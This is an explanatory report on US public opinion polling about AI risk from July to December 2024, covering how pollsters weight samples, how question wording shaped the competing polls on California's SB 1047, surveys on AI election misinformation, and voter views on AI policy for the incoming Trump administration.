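# Public opinion polling on AI risk in the United States, July to December 2024

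## Who was polling on AI in 2024, and how to read the results

In the second half of 2024, pollsters repeatedly asked Americans how they felt about artificial intelligence and whether and how the government should respond to it. They also asked about jobs. The polling was partly prompted by politics. California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In the presidential campaign, Donald Trump promised to repeal Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI safety. "AI risk" in these surveys can mean anything from fake information about a candidate to human extinction, so a percentage means little unless the reader knows which risk the question was about.

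Many respondents had little first-hand experience with AI. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) found that in August 2024 only a third of U.S. adults had ever used an AI chatbot. In a YouGov poll at the end of November, 12% said they knew a great deal about AI. Opinions based on so little experience and knowledge can shift with the wording of a question, and some polls on SB 1047 had opposite results.

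### The pollsters

Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan organisation that takes no policy positions, interviews members of its American Trends Panel. This is a probability panel, a standing group of respondents recruited by random sampling. Pew mails invitations to random home addresses, which has the advantage of giving nearly all U.S. adults a chance of selection (Pew Research Center, *Americans in both parties are concerned over the impact of AI*, 2024).

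Random recruitment keeps people from volunteering themselves into Pew's panel, but most of the people invited don't take part. For Pew's main AI survey of August 2024, about 11% of the people invited answered the recruitment survey, 73% of those agreed to join the panel, 40% of those who joined were still active, and 91% of the panel members sampled completed the questionnaire. Together, these rates give a cumulative response rate of 3%.

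Gallup also runs a probability panel, which it recruits through random phone numbers and addresses. It often works with a partner, and ran its late 2024 AI survey with Telescope, an organisation that has some stake in the subject because it backs products meant to help communities cope with AI-driven job losses (Gallup, 2025).

YouGov is a commercial pollster that publishes its own polls and can also be hired by outside sponsors. It uses an opt-in panel, which means that people sign up to take online surveys, in this case for pay, and the pollster weights their answers afterwards to resemble the population. The method note in YouGov (2024) describes an extra step called sample matching, in which YouGov draws a random sample of people from a large Census Bureau survey, then picks panel members who resemble them.

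One such sponsor was the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours AI regulation and commissions polls to make the case for it. Its first poll, in July 2023, used YouGov's opt-in panel. For its 2024 polls on SB 1047, AIPI gave the source of its respondents only as "web panels", which are also opt-in. In its launch announcement, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, AIPI wrote that the field lacked an organisation "to both gauge and shape public opinion", and that it meant to use what it learned to "pressure lawmakers to take action". Its press releases in September 2024 ended with the same passages. AIPI now calls itself an "independent research organization", while its founder, Daniel Colson, separately runs a lobbying non-profit. Slingshot, the public-relations firm that managed the launch, recounts in *The Artificial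 Intelligence Policy Institute* that it pitched the polls to reporters as exclusives.

None of this makes AIPI's numbers false. A sponsor's interest affects what a poll asks, how it describes the subject, and which results reach a headline. Press releases also contain simple mistakes. AIPI's launch announcement gives the share of voters who thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe as 83% at the top and 86% in the list of findings.

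### Weighting and the margin of error

No panel matches the country's population exactly, so every pollster here weights the answers. Suppose women are half the population but 40% of a sample. The pollster counts each woman as 1.25 people and each man as 0.83, so that each group makes up half of the weighted sample. Pew weights by many traits, including age, education, race, party, religion and how often people use the internet. YouGov's traits include age, education and past votes. AIPI's 2024 polls of Californians were weighted by education, gender, race, 2020 election results and "survey engagement", presumably some measure of how people take surveys. They weren't weighted by age, which is a little surprising because young and old people often disagree about AI.

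Weighting corrects only the imbalances that a pollster can measure. If people who join online panels are more comfortable with technology than other people of the same age and party, weighting by age and party won't correct that difference.

It also has a price in precision. The margin of error is the range within which sampling chance alone would usually keep a result ("usually" means 95 times in 100). For a simple random sample of 1,000 people who split evenly on a question, it is

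1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 0.031,

or ±3.1 points. AIPI's poll of 9 July 2024, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, hosts as the Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), had exactly 1,000 respondents, yet AIPI reported ±5.2. Run the formula backwards and ±5.2 turns out to be the precision of a simple random sample of (0.98 / 0.052)² ≈ 355 people. In effect, the other 645 interviews paid for the weighting. When some respondents count for several people and others for a fraction of one, the result leans on fewer individuals than the headline number suggests.

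Statisticians call the ratio of the two sample sizes, here about 2.8, the design effect. Few pollsters report it, but Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) does for a probability-panel survey of 1,330 adults on AI. Its design effect of 1.68 raises the margin of error from the ±2.7 points given by the simple formula to ±3.5. For other polls, the design effect can be calculated from the reported margin, as in the last column below. These figures are approximate because pollsters round their margins.

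| Poll | Interviews | Margin by the simple formula | Margin reported | Equivalent simple random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, August 2024 | 5,410 | ±1.3 | ±1.6 | 3,750 |
| Gallup, Nov–Dec 2024 | 3,975 | ±1.6 | ±2.6 | 1,420 |
| YouGov, Nov–Dec 2024 | 1,110 | ±2.9 | about ±4 | 600 |
| AIPI, California, July 2024 | 1,000 | ±3.1 | ±5.2 | 355 |
| AIPI, California, September 2024 | 1,018 | ±3.1 | ±3.5 | 780 |

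Weighting reduced the effective sample size of Gallup's probability panel by as large a share as it did for AIPI's July poll, so a wide margin of error doesn't mean a poll is bad. If anything, it suggests that the pollster accounted for the weighting. AIPI's September margin, reported in *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, is oddly narrower than its July margin, given that the two polls had nearly the same size and the same weighting variables. Either the September sample needed much lighter weighting or AIPI calculated the margin differently.

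For every poll in the table, the margin of error is wider for subgroups than for the full sample. Pew's, for example, rises from ±1.6 percentage points to ±4.1 for adults under 30. The formula also accounts only for chance in sampling, not for leading wording. Using it for an opt-in panel means assuming that volunteers, once weighted, behave like a random sample.

### What the wording does

In an informed question, the pollster describes a proposal, and often the arguments about it, before asking for a view. AIPI opened its July poll with one about SB 1047, which it described as a bill requiring safety tests and making developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken appropriate precautions. AIPI told respondents that supporters feared future models would help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that opponents thought the bill's backers were "fear mongering" and expected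 red tape that would drive companies out of California. It then asked whether respondents supported the legislation.

There is a decent case for describing a bill before asking about it, because few people follow state bills on AI and many would otherwise be guessing from the title. But the answers then measure what people think after reading that particular description, which differs from what the public thinks. The description's wording ("safety tests", "appropriate precautions") can affect the answers considerably, and so can the order of the questions. Before AIPI asked whether Newsom should sign the bill, its respondents had read the same arguments twice and judged eight of the bill's provisions one at a time.

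Critics of such questions sometimes call the survey a push poll. Strictly, a push poll is campaigning disguised as a survey, in which the caller wants to spread a message to as many voters as possible and has little interest in their answers. In the 2024 dispute over SB 1047, people used the term loosely for a survey with a leading question. That criticism can be fair even when the survey isn't a push poll in the strict sense, since a genuine survey can still have leading questions.

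Wording affects results even when a question includes no description. AIPI's first poll, on 18–21 July 2023, found 62% of voters primarily concerned about AI and 21% primarily excited. Pew asked a similar question about ten days later and found 52% more concerned and 10% more excited. Pew also offered a third answer, "equally concerned and excited", which 36% chose. AIPI surveyed voters and Pew surveyed all adults, so the results aren't perfectly comparable, but a popular middle option would account for most of the gap.

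### The public mood in late 2024

Pew's version of that question is the best single gauge of general feeling, because Pew has repeated it for years on the same probability panel. Pew asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In its survey of 5,410 adults on 12–18 August 2024, 51% chose more concerned, 11% more excited and 38% equally both. McClain and colleagues published the result in April 2025.

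The question list in Pew Research Center (2026) gives the whole series. The "more concerned" share was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022, then jumped to 52% by the summer of 2023. It has hardly changed since. It was 51% in August 2024, 50% in June 2025, and 52% in the latest survey of 3,488 adults on 22–28 June 2026, when excitement was down to 9%. Pew worded the 2021 question differently and put a short explanation of AI programs before it, but asked the 2022 and 2023 questions identically, so wording can't explain the jump.

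The differences since 2023 are too small to distinguish from sampling error. Opinion within particular groups can still change while the total stays steady. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reports that concern among young adults has continued to rise. In its separate series with Bentley University, Gallup (2026) found that attitudes cooled in 2026 after two years of improvement.

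Pew asked 1,013 AI experts the same question. It found them through the author and speaker lists of 21 conferences. Among them, 47% were more excited than concerned and 15% were more concerned than excited, nearly the opposite of the public's answers. Pew did not weight the experts' answers, and they represent only the experts who replied. Pew also found that 35% of the public thought AI was extremely or very likely to cause major harm to humans over the next 20 years, compared with 20% of the experts.

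YouGov asked about extinction, a much more severe outcome than "major harm". From 27 November to 3 December 2024, it asked 1,110 adult citizens how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 36% said they were very or somewhat concerned. The share was 49% among those who said they knew a great deal about AI, but that group had only about 130 people, so the margin of error is at least eight points.

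YouGov has asked the question several times:

| Date | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |
| March–April 2026 | 45% |

The first reading, from YouGov, has by far the largest sample, at 20,810 adults. The second comes from YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), the two 2025 readings from YouGov (2025), and the latest from YouGov (2026), with 1,099 respondents. The polls of late 2024 recorded the lowest level of this fear in the series. It has since risen nine points, more than the roughly five and a half points that chance could readily produce in samples of this size. The earlier fall is harder to judge because the polls differed. Both 2023 readings come from polls of all adults, and in April of that year the question came third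 in a three-question poll. The late 2024 reading comes from a longer survey of adult citizens only, and in the published 2026 questionnaire the question follows a list of fifteen other possible harms.

The wording is also ambiguous. Someone who thinks AI is very unlikely to cause extinction, but that extinction would be terrible, could honestly answer either "very concerned" or "not very concerned". Asking about belief gives different numbers. In AIPI's 2023 launch poll, on the same YouGov panel, 76% of voters agreed that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, thirty points above the share who had told YouGov in April that they were concerned about it. People can believe something could happen without worrying about it much. In the 2026 survey, 18% were very concerned about extinction, fewer than for any of the fifteen other harms, compared with 63% for deepfakes.

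Worry about AI also doesn't translate directly into votes. Salience is how much an issue matters to people when they vote, not which side they take, and AIPI itself conceded in September 2024 that AI was "less salient as a political issue than other topics". Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports on a survey of 3,008 registered voters from May and June 2026. In that survey, 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, and 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Of the voters who expected extinction, more than nine in ten ranked at least two other issues higher.

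## California's AI safety bill: the polls before and after the veto

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered AI models that took more than $100 million and 10²⁶ computing operations to train, more than any known model was thought to have cost. Developers would have had to write a safety plan before training such a model, keep the ability to shut it down, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. The bill aimed to prevent very large harms, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks doing at least $500 million of damage, and the state's Attorney General could have sued developers who did not comply. Wiener amended it on 15 August after objections from industry. He dropped a proposed state office called the Frontier Model Division but kept a new Board of Frontier Models, as MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes*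 explains. The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), he objected that the bill put strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of large systems, regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

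Groups with a position on the bill funded most of the polling. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, one of three groups that co-sponsored SB 1047, paid for David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024). Another co-sponsor, Economic Security Project Action, paid for YouGov's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024). The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, hired the polling firm Bold Decision, whose partner Adam Rosenblatt wrote up the results in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024). AIPI ran four polls. It announced the first in *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047* and the second in *Poll: Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047*. Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, reported the third in The American Prospect, and AIPI wrote the fourth with Dean Ball, a critic of the bill. An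 independent statewide poll, USC's *State poll* (2024), was a joint project of the University of Southern California and two state universities.

| Dates in 2024 | Pollster and sponsor | Sample | What respondents read | Support–oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–22 May | David Binder Research, for the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm | 800 likely California voters | Safety tests and safeguards, no objections | 77% support |
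| 9 July | AIPI | 1,000 California voters | Tests and liability, arguments from both sides | 59–20 |
| 4–5 August | AIPI | 1,000 California voters | Arguments from both sides | 65–25 |
| 9–12 August | Bold Decision, for the Chamber of Commerce | 1,005 likely California voters | State agency, fines on startups, objections only | 28–46 |
| Late August | AIPI | Californians | Same opening description as in July | 70% support |
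| 11–13 September | YouGov, for Economic Security Project Action | 1,136 registered voters, national | Nearly the same text as in May | 78–12 on the bill, 80–20 on signing it |
| 13–14 September | AIPI with Dean Ball | 1,018 likely California voters | Jointly written, arguments from both sides | 62–25 |
| 12–25 September | USC and partners | 1,685 likely California voters | A bill requiring safety measures | 57–15 |

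### Why the Chamber's poll came out the other way

AIPI finished its second poll on 5 August and found 65% support for the bill. Four days later Bold Decision began interviewing California voters, also online, and found 28% support. The 37-point gap reflects the very different things the two groups had read, since sampling chance can't produce a gap that large between samples of 1,000, and voters don't change their minds that fast about a bill few people follow.

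Bold Decision's respondents first read that California had long led the world in technology and that many believed AI would benefit consumers everywhere. They also read that experts thought AI could bring the state $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs within five years. California's total population is about 39 million. Respondents then rated how important it was for California to lead the industry, and 80% called it very or somewhat important. After that, they read that SB 1047 would create a state agency to determine how AI models can be developed, and could make "small startup companies" pay tens of millions of dollars for not carrying out "orders from state bureaucrats". They also read that some people thought such rules would drive companies and jobs out of California.

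That text gives no reason to support the law. It leaves out the safety tests and the catastrophic harms, and the word "safe" first appears in the next question.

Lovely obtained the question's full wording and published it on the day the Assembly voted, after the Chamber had placed the result in Politico's California newsletter. Wiener told Lovely it was the most "manipulative push poll question" he had ever seen and that it described "a made-up bill no one is authoring". His complaint is fair in that the question was leading, but the survey wasn't a push poll in the strict sense, because Bold Decision interviewed an ordinary sample and reported the answers.

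Denise Davis replied for the Chamber that the question came directly from language in the bill, and pointed to the text on financial penalties. That defence is partly right, because the bill did contain penalties. When the interviews took place, it also still contained the Frontier Model Division, which an analysis for the California Assembly describes as a division inside an existing agency. Wiener removed the Division three days after the interviews ended, so that part of the question's description was out of date by the time the Chamber promoted the poll. The question's mention of startups is much harder to defend. The bill covered a company only if it spent more than $100 million training a model, or more than $10 million adapting one that was already covered, and few small startups have that much money.

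Rosenblatt's memo also overstates its own data. It opens by reporting that voters "express great concern" that bills like SB 1047 would hurt innovation and jobs. Respondents had read that claim, but none of the five questions printed in the memo asked whether they agreed with it. Opposition still fell short of a majority, at 46%, with 26% choosing "neutral". A Democratic strategist with no connection to the bill told Lovely it was surprising that such a slanted question hadn't produced more opposition.

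### What the supporters' questions left out

The highest support came from questions with the opposite fault. David Binder Research described a proposal that would make companies test their most powerful AI systems before release. If a test showed that a system could shut down the power grid, disrupt the financial system or help create biological weapons, the company would have to add "reasonable safeguards" or answer to the Attorney General. The description didn't mention any costs or critics. Support was 77%, including 55% who supported the proposal strongly, and rose to 82% after respondents heard more about its core provisions.

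YouGov's September question added an introduction about California's legislature and then repeated this description almost word for word; 78% of respondents expressed support. Economic Security Project Action, the sponsor, wrote in *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) that the national results "echo" Binder's. Similar results are unsurprising because both groups read nearly the same text. But Binder drew its sample from California's voter file and YouGov used a national opt-in panel, so the agreement suggests that most voters anywhere would like the proposal as described. Neither poll measured how many would have changed their minds on hearing an objection.

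The 80% in the headline comes from YouGov's second question, which asked whether Newsom should sign the bill or reject it. YouGov's published results list no "not sure" answer for that question, though 10% had chosen one on the first. Support rose from 78% to 80% between the two questions and opposition rose from 12% to 20%, so on balance most of the undecided moved to "reject." In July, AIPI had asked Californians nearly the same question with a "not sure" option, and 52% wanted Newsom to sign, 14% wanted a veto and 34% were unsure. Excluding the unsure, 79% wanted him to sign. Omitting a "not sure" option can therefore account for much of the difference between a bare majority and "an overwhelming 80%."

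AIPI's own questions were fairer than these because they also presented the opponents' side. But they made the opponents look rather bad by having them accuse the other side of "fear mongering", a phrase that can make the speaker seem evasive. The strategist who had criticised the Chamber thought AIPI's version was much fairer, but accepted that people could disagree about which arguments it should have used.

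### The poll that both sides wrote

In September, Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center and a sceptic of AI regulation, agreed on a set of questions with AIPI's director, Daniel Colson. AIPI put them to 1,018 likely voters. This was the only poll on SB 1047 that a supporter and an opponent wrote together, so it is the best test of what Californians thought after hearing a reasonable case from each side.

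Its opening question is drier than the others. Respondents read that the bill would require safety protocols, audits and certificates of compliance, create a new state board, and let the Attorney General bring civil actions. They then read a serious argument from opponents, that the bill could concentrate power in the AI industry by harming open-source AI (models whose developers publish them for anyone to use and modify), followed by supporters' usual argument about cyberattacks and biological weapons. 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it, with majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans in favour.

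That is close to AIPI's earlier results, so the "fear mongering" argument probably hadn't swayed many people. Like the Chamber's respondents, Ball's and Colson's heard about a new state body and legal action against companies, but most of them supported the bill anyway. Unlike the Chamber's respondents, they were also told what the rules were for. The opening question does favour supporters, because it puts their argument last and leaves out the worry about companies and jobs leaving California.

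The poll then asked about the dispute in two other ways:

| What respondents chose between | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting or opposing the bill | 62% | 25% |
| The arguments for and against it | 54% | 28% |
| Its named backers and named critics | 48% | 33% |

The table reports answers to three different questions, so the falling support it shows doesn't necessarily mean that people turned against the bill as they learned more about it. A person can like a bill and still find one of its critics' arguments better. The second question added arguments against the bill, including that AI laws should deal with current harms and that long-term risks are a matter for the national government. The third listed people and organisations on each side, along with their reasons. The backers included Elon Musk, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and a large union.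 The critics included Nancy Pelosi, San Francisco's mayor London Breed, and many AI startups and investors.

The party figures in AIPI's release suggest that naming the bill's backers and opponents lowered Democrats' support. Among Democrats, 68% supported the bill, 61% preferred the supporters' arguments, and 50% sided with the named backers. The Republican figures were 53%, 46% and 47%. Independents fell from 58% on the first question to 45% on the last, and the release gives no figure for the second. The 11-point drop among Democrats at the last step came just after voters learned that Pelosi opposed the bill and Musk supported it, while Republican support barely changed. Many people seem to have used the names as a shortcut, which is reasonable for someone who has only just heard of a bill. The drop also hints that support might have been weaker in a real campaign, with prominent Democrats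 opposing the bill on television.

Bold Decision asked whether AI policy was best addressed at the federal or the state level, and respondents favored the federal level, 51% to 25%. Ball and Colson asked whether California should take the lead if Congress stayed inactive, or leave the matter to the federal government, and respondents favored California taking the lead, 47% to 34%. These results don't necessarily conflict, since a voter could want a national law and support a state law until there is one.

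Ball doesn't seem to have published his own account of the poll, and AIPI's release contains no quotation from him. After the veto he wrote, in a passage reproduced on the blog Astral Codex Ten, that "given public sentiment about AI", a broad anti-technology alliance might be the easiest path for the bill's disappointed supporters. This suggests he didn't think the polls had the direction of public opinion wrong.

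The university poll, from a more neutral source, supports the same conclusion. It found 56.9% of voters in favour of the bill and 14.7% opposed, and more than a quarter took neither side. USC's release, however, summarises the bill favourably, as requiring developers of advanced models to adopt safety measures.

### Did support grow over the summer?

AIPI's three solo polls run 59%, 65%, 70%, which looks like a steady climb. To judge whether two polls differ by more than chance, combine their margins of error by squaring them, adding the squares and taking the root. For July and early August that gives

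√(5.2² + 4.9²) ≈ 7.1 points.

The rise from 59% to 65% could therefore be due to chance alone, but the rise from 59% to 70% is larger than chance would usually produce, assuming the late August poll had a similar margin of error.

More people gave an opinion on the bill in early August than in July. In July 22% were unsure, while the support and opposition figures for early August leave at most about 10%. Support for requiring safety measures rose from 74% to 83%, and support for making developers liable for catastrophic harm rose from 70% to 80%. Opposition to the bill as a whole also rose, from 20% to 25%. Among people who took a side, the share in favour hardly changed, at 75% in July, 72% in early August and 71% in the September poll with Ball.

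The late August figure is harder to interpret because Wiener had amended the bill in the meantime. The milder bill might well have won more support, but only respondents who had followed the news could have known that it had changed. AIPI opened its question with the same sentence as in July, about safety tests and liability, which covers none of the parts he removed. The early August poll gives some reason to doubt that voters wanted the amendments, since 56% had said the Frontier Model Division should stay and 16% that it should go. Support may also have risen because news coverage had made the bill more familiar. The September polls don't show whether the rise lasted, because their wording was different.

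### How much the bill mattered to voters

AIPI's July questionnaire, which the Future of Life Institute hosts, is the most revealing on salience because the same people answered fifteen questions. While 59% supported the bill, 47% said their own representatives should vote for it and 38% were unsure. By then they had read so much about the bill that their doubt can't have come from knowing too little about its contents. Telling a legislator what to do takes more conviction than approving of an idea in a survey.

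When asked how a vote for SB 1047 by their state representative would affect their own vote, 47% of respondents said it would make no difference, 38% said they would be more likely to support the representative, and 16% said they would be more likely to oppose them. This is a net gain for legislators who backed the bill, but the effect in an election would probably be smaller, since respondents had spent the whole survey thinking about AI and would have other things in mind when they voted.

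In a poll of 902 Latino voters in the state, eight in ten said they would be more likely to vote for a candidate who supports regulating AI to make it "safe, secure, and trustworthy" (Latino Community Foundation, 2024). That wording is hard to object to, so the result may overstate how strongly the voters felt. Economic Security Project Action cites the same poll as finding 75% support for SB 1047. When asked to name the top issues facing the country, the same voters chose the cost of living, housing, and jobs and the economy.

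AIPI's July survey also asked whether SB 1047 was too aggressive, just right or not aggressive enough, without a "not sure" option, and 60% chose "just right". About a third of the sample had been unable to say whether Newsom should sign the bill, but nearly all of them answered this question. Some of the approval in these polls must therefore come from people picking a reasonable-sounding answer from a list.

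Newsom vetoed a bill that a majority supported but weren't paying much attention to. That would have made the veto less politically risky than the headline numbers suggest, though we can't tell from the polls how he weighed that risk.

### After the veto

No pollster appears to have asked Californians about the veto itself. USC and its partners finished interviewing four days before the veto and published their result the day after.

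After the veto, the bill's supporters cited the earlier polls again. *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (Economic Security California Action, 2024) described SB 1047 as "supported by 80% of voters nationally", a figure from the question that offered no "not sure" option. Fortune (2024) also cited the YouGov poll in its report on the veto. *SB 1047 was vetoed* (ThomasW, 2024) reproduced a joint release in which the bill's sponsors listed "77% of California voters" among the members of a broad coalition behind it. That figure came from Binder's May poll, whose respondents had approved a description that didn't name the bill, months before the final amendments.

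Lovely made the fullest case in an October article for The Guardian. He wrote that six statewide polls giving arguments for and against the bill had found strong majorities in support, and that support had risen over time. The count is hard to reproduce, because only four polls clearly fit, all of them AIPI's, including the one with Ball. Binder's question gave no opposing argument, while the Chamber's gave only opposing arguments and found more opposition than support. To reach six, Lovely would have to include two of the following three: Binder's poll, the university poll and the poll of Latino voters. The claim about rising support rests on AIPI's three summer polls, and the joint poll he cites a few lines later found less support than the last of them. His figure of at least 80% support for the bill's main provisions matches AIPI's early August release.

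Lovely conceded that groups sympathetic to SB 1047 had commissioned or conducted all of those polls, which weakened his evidence. He could have answered this objection better with the university poll, which neither camp ran and which had already been published on 30 September. It found support almost four times as high as opposition.

Ball proposed splitting SB 1047 into smaller pieces and asking separately about audits, whistleblower protections and transparency. On a podcast by the legal publication Lawfare, he called transparency about companies' safety plans one of the bill's smarter ideas. California's next attempt, Wiener's SB 53, was close to what Ball proposed. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It leaves out SB 1047's shutdown requirement and yearly outside audits. Newsom signed it in late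 September 2025 as the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (Carnegie California, 2025).

Advocates still commission polls about the state's AI rules. Tech Oversight Project's *TOP-PPP POLL* (2026) reported that most voters in one Republican-held California district opposed efforts by their congressman, Jay Obernolte, to "weaken" the state's protections against catastrophic AI risk. "Weaken" is the sponsor's description of what he was doing, and few people will say in a poll that they want weaker protection from a catastrophe.

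## The presidential election and the incoming Trump administration

Outside California, pollsters had no bill like SB 1047 to ask about, so they asked whether AI would corrupt the presidential election and what the winner should do about AI.

### Fear of AI fakes

Pew Research Center surveyed 9,720 adults from 26 August to 2 September 2024. The question list in its *American Trends Panel Wave 153* (2024) shows that Pew asked about half of them, 4,878 people, the AI questions. Of these, 57% were extremely or very concerned that people trying to influence the election would use AI to spread fake or misleading information about the candidates, while 6% had little or no concern. More generally, 39% expected AI to be used mostly for bad purposes in the campaign, 5% mostly for good ones and 27% for an even mix, and the rest weren't sure.

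Democrats (58%) and Republicans (56%) were about equally likely to be highly concerned. Concern differed more by age, with 68% of people aged 65 and over highly concerned, compared with 48% of adults under 30. Yet all age groups were about equally likely to expect mostly bad uses, and 39% of the oldest group had no firm expectation, compared with 17% of the youngest.

Pew asked the other half of its sample about companies such as Facebook, X, TikTok and Google. It found that 77% said these companies had a responsibility to prevent misuse of their platforms to influence the election, but only 20% were at least somewhat confident that the companies would do so.

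A chatbot can also mislead voters without anyone intending it, by getting facts wrong. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2024* (2024) reports a survey that covered this risk, for which 1,019 adults from a probability panel were interviewed between 29 July and 8 August. USAFacts, a nonprofit that publishes government data, funded the survey and collaborated on it (AP-NORC, 2024). Of those surveyed, 64% weren't confident that information from AI chatbots or search results was reliable, and 27% trusted AI at least moderately to report the election's outcome accurately. More people thought AI would make facts about the election harder to find (43%) than easier (16%). Only a third of adults had ever used a chatbot, so at least about half of those who doubted the information must never have tried one.

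Concern about AI misinformation in the election was probably about as common in August 2023, before most of the campaign, as it was a year later. *The origin of public concerns over AI supercharging misinformation* (Yan, Morrow and colleagues, 2025) used a survey of 1,000 adults from that month, recruited by the survey firm Dynata to fill demographic quotas, not at random. In that survey, 83% were somewhat or very concerned that AI could spread misinformation in the election. Pew's later figure of 57% leaves out another 25% who were "somewhat concerned", and including them brings it to 82%.

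Having used AI tools made no clear difference to people's concern. Following AI news did. Each step up a seven-point scale, from never seeing such news to seeing it several times an hour, went with 28% higher odds of being concerned. People who got their AI news from television had 47% higher odds than those who didn't. (Odds overstate the difference a little to the untrained eye: if 80% of non-viewers are concerned, the odds are 4 to 1, and raising them by 47% gives 5.9 to 1, which is about 85%.)

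The television result is fragile. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 3% higher odds to 111% higher, and television was the only one of seven news sources to pass the usual test of significance. Even if no source mattered, seven independent tests would produce at least one such result about 30% of the time (1 − 0.95⁷). The link with following AI news in general is much stronger statistically, but a single survey can't establish which came first, because people who already worry about AI may seek out news about it.

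### Whether voters saw any

No pollster appears to have asked Americans after the vote whether they had seen AI fakes. The nearest survey is a Morning Consult poll of 2,001 registered voters, run on 16–19 October for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy. MacKenzie's *Polling Shows Most Voters Say They've Been Exposed to AI Misinformation* reports that 55% said they had been exposed to AI-generated fake information during the campaign. In a survey that autumn by the security company McAfee, 63% said they had seen a political deepfake (a realistic fake image, video or recording) in the past 60 days, and about half of those said it had some influence on their vote. McAfee sells protection against deepfakes, and FOX Business' *Nearly 50% of voters said deepfakes had some influence on election decision* (2024) does not give the survey's sample size or margin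 of error.

In both surveys, someone fooled by a fake will answer "no", and someone who wrongly suspects a real photograph will answer "yes". A larger sample would not fix this, so the October figures are better evidence of what people believed they had seen than of what was in circulation. Voters knew that fakes were hard to spot. In an Elon University survey from April, nearly half doubted their own ability to detect altered media, and about seven in ten thought most voters couldn't detect fake photos and videos (Imagining the Digital Future Center's *More than three-fourths of Americans fear abuses of artificial intelligence* (2024)).

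*Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) cites research finding that about 12% of the images in ordinary users' posts about the election on X were AI-generated. Regular users of X could easily have seen some, but an AI-generated image may be an obvious joke. The fact-checking site PolitiFact cited a study that found AI images spread less than traditional memes, and pointed out that prominent people hardly needed AI images to spread a claim. Trump repeated in speeches and interviews that illegal immigrants were being brought in to vote, and by October more than half of Americans said they were concerned about noncitizens voting.

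### What voters wanted from the winner

Fortune reported in July 2024 that Biden's October 2023 executive order used Korean War-era national security powers to scrutinise high-risk commercial AI, though most of the order dealt with the government's own use of AI and with technical standards. In their platform that month, Republicans called the order a "dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation" and promised to repeal it and instead support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". The Trump campaign didn't answer Fortune's request for details, so voters had little information about what this support would involve.

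Neither Biden nor Trump began 2024 with a clear advantage on AI. When AIPI asked 1,021 voters in January whom they trusted more on the issue, 32% said Biden, 29% said Trump, and 36% weren't sure (AIPI's *Voters Prefer Candidates Who Want to Regulate AI*).

In late June, AIPI interviewed 1,040 Americans, and TIME published the results exclusively in July. Among both Democrats and Republicans, 75% preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" to "moving forward on AI as fast as possible to be the first country" with extremely powerful AI. The careful option also promised to keep dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which hardly anyone would oppose, and this may partly explain the agreement between the parties. Responses to another question were less lopsided. Half of voters wanted the United States to use its lead to prevent any country from building a powerful AI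 system, through safety restrictions and testing, while 23% wanted it to build one as fast as possible and gain a decisive advantage over China.

Colson told TIME that voters reject both stopping AI and giving industry free rein, and that they overwhelmingly want a "third path" when AIPI offers one. That may well be true of AI, but people tend to like the middle option on many subjects, and pollsters determine what that option is when they choose the extremes.

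AIPI's next national poll, of nearly 1,000 people in the week of the Republican convention, asked about Trump directly. Robertson (2024) reported the results in *What voters want on AI from Trump*, published in a Politico newsletter. Among Republicans, 43% favoured repealing Biden's order, 20 points more than among Democrats, so the platform's promise lacked majority support in Trump's own party. Robertson gives neither the question's wording nor the share who were unsure, so the result doesn't show that most Republicans wanted to keep the order. On a broader question about regulation, 29% of the whole sample chose "not sure". If a similar share of Republicans were unsure about repeal, more of them would still have favoured it (43%) than opposed it (28%).

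That broader question offered a second Trump administration a choice of policies:

| Policy for a second Trump administration | All | Biden voters | Trump voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| As strict as possible | 29% | 30% | 31% |
| Remove barriers, but add rules to make AI safe | 38% | 35% | 44% |
| Remove all regulations on AI | 4% | 5% | 3% |

Trump voters were no more likely than Biden voters to support removing every rule. But the middle option combined deregulation with regulation, so Trump voters could have chosen it for either reason. Some of the campaign's more specific positions also did poorly with them. Only 33% agreed with easing regulations on power generation for AI, while 37% opposed it, and 31% agreed with Trump's running mate, JD Vance, that open-source models were an answer to political bias in AI.

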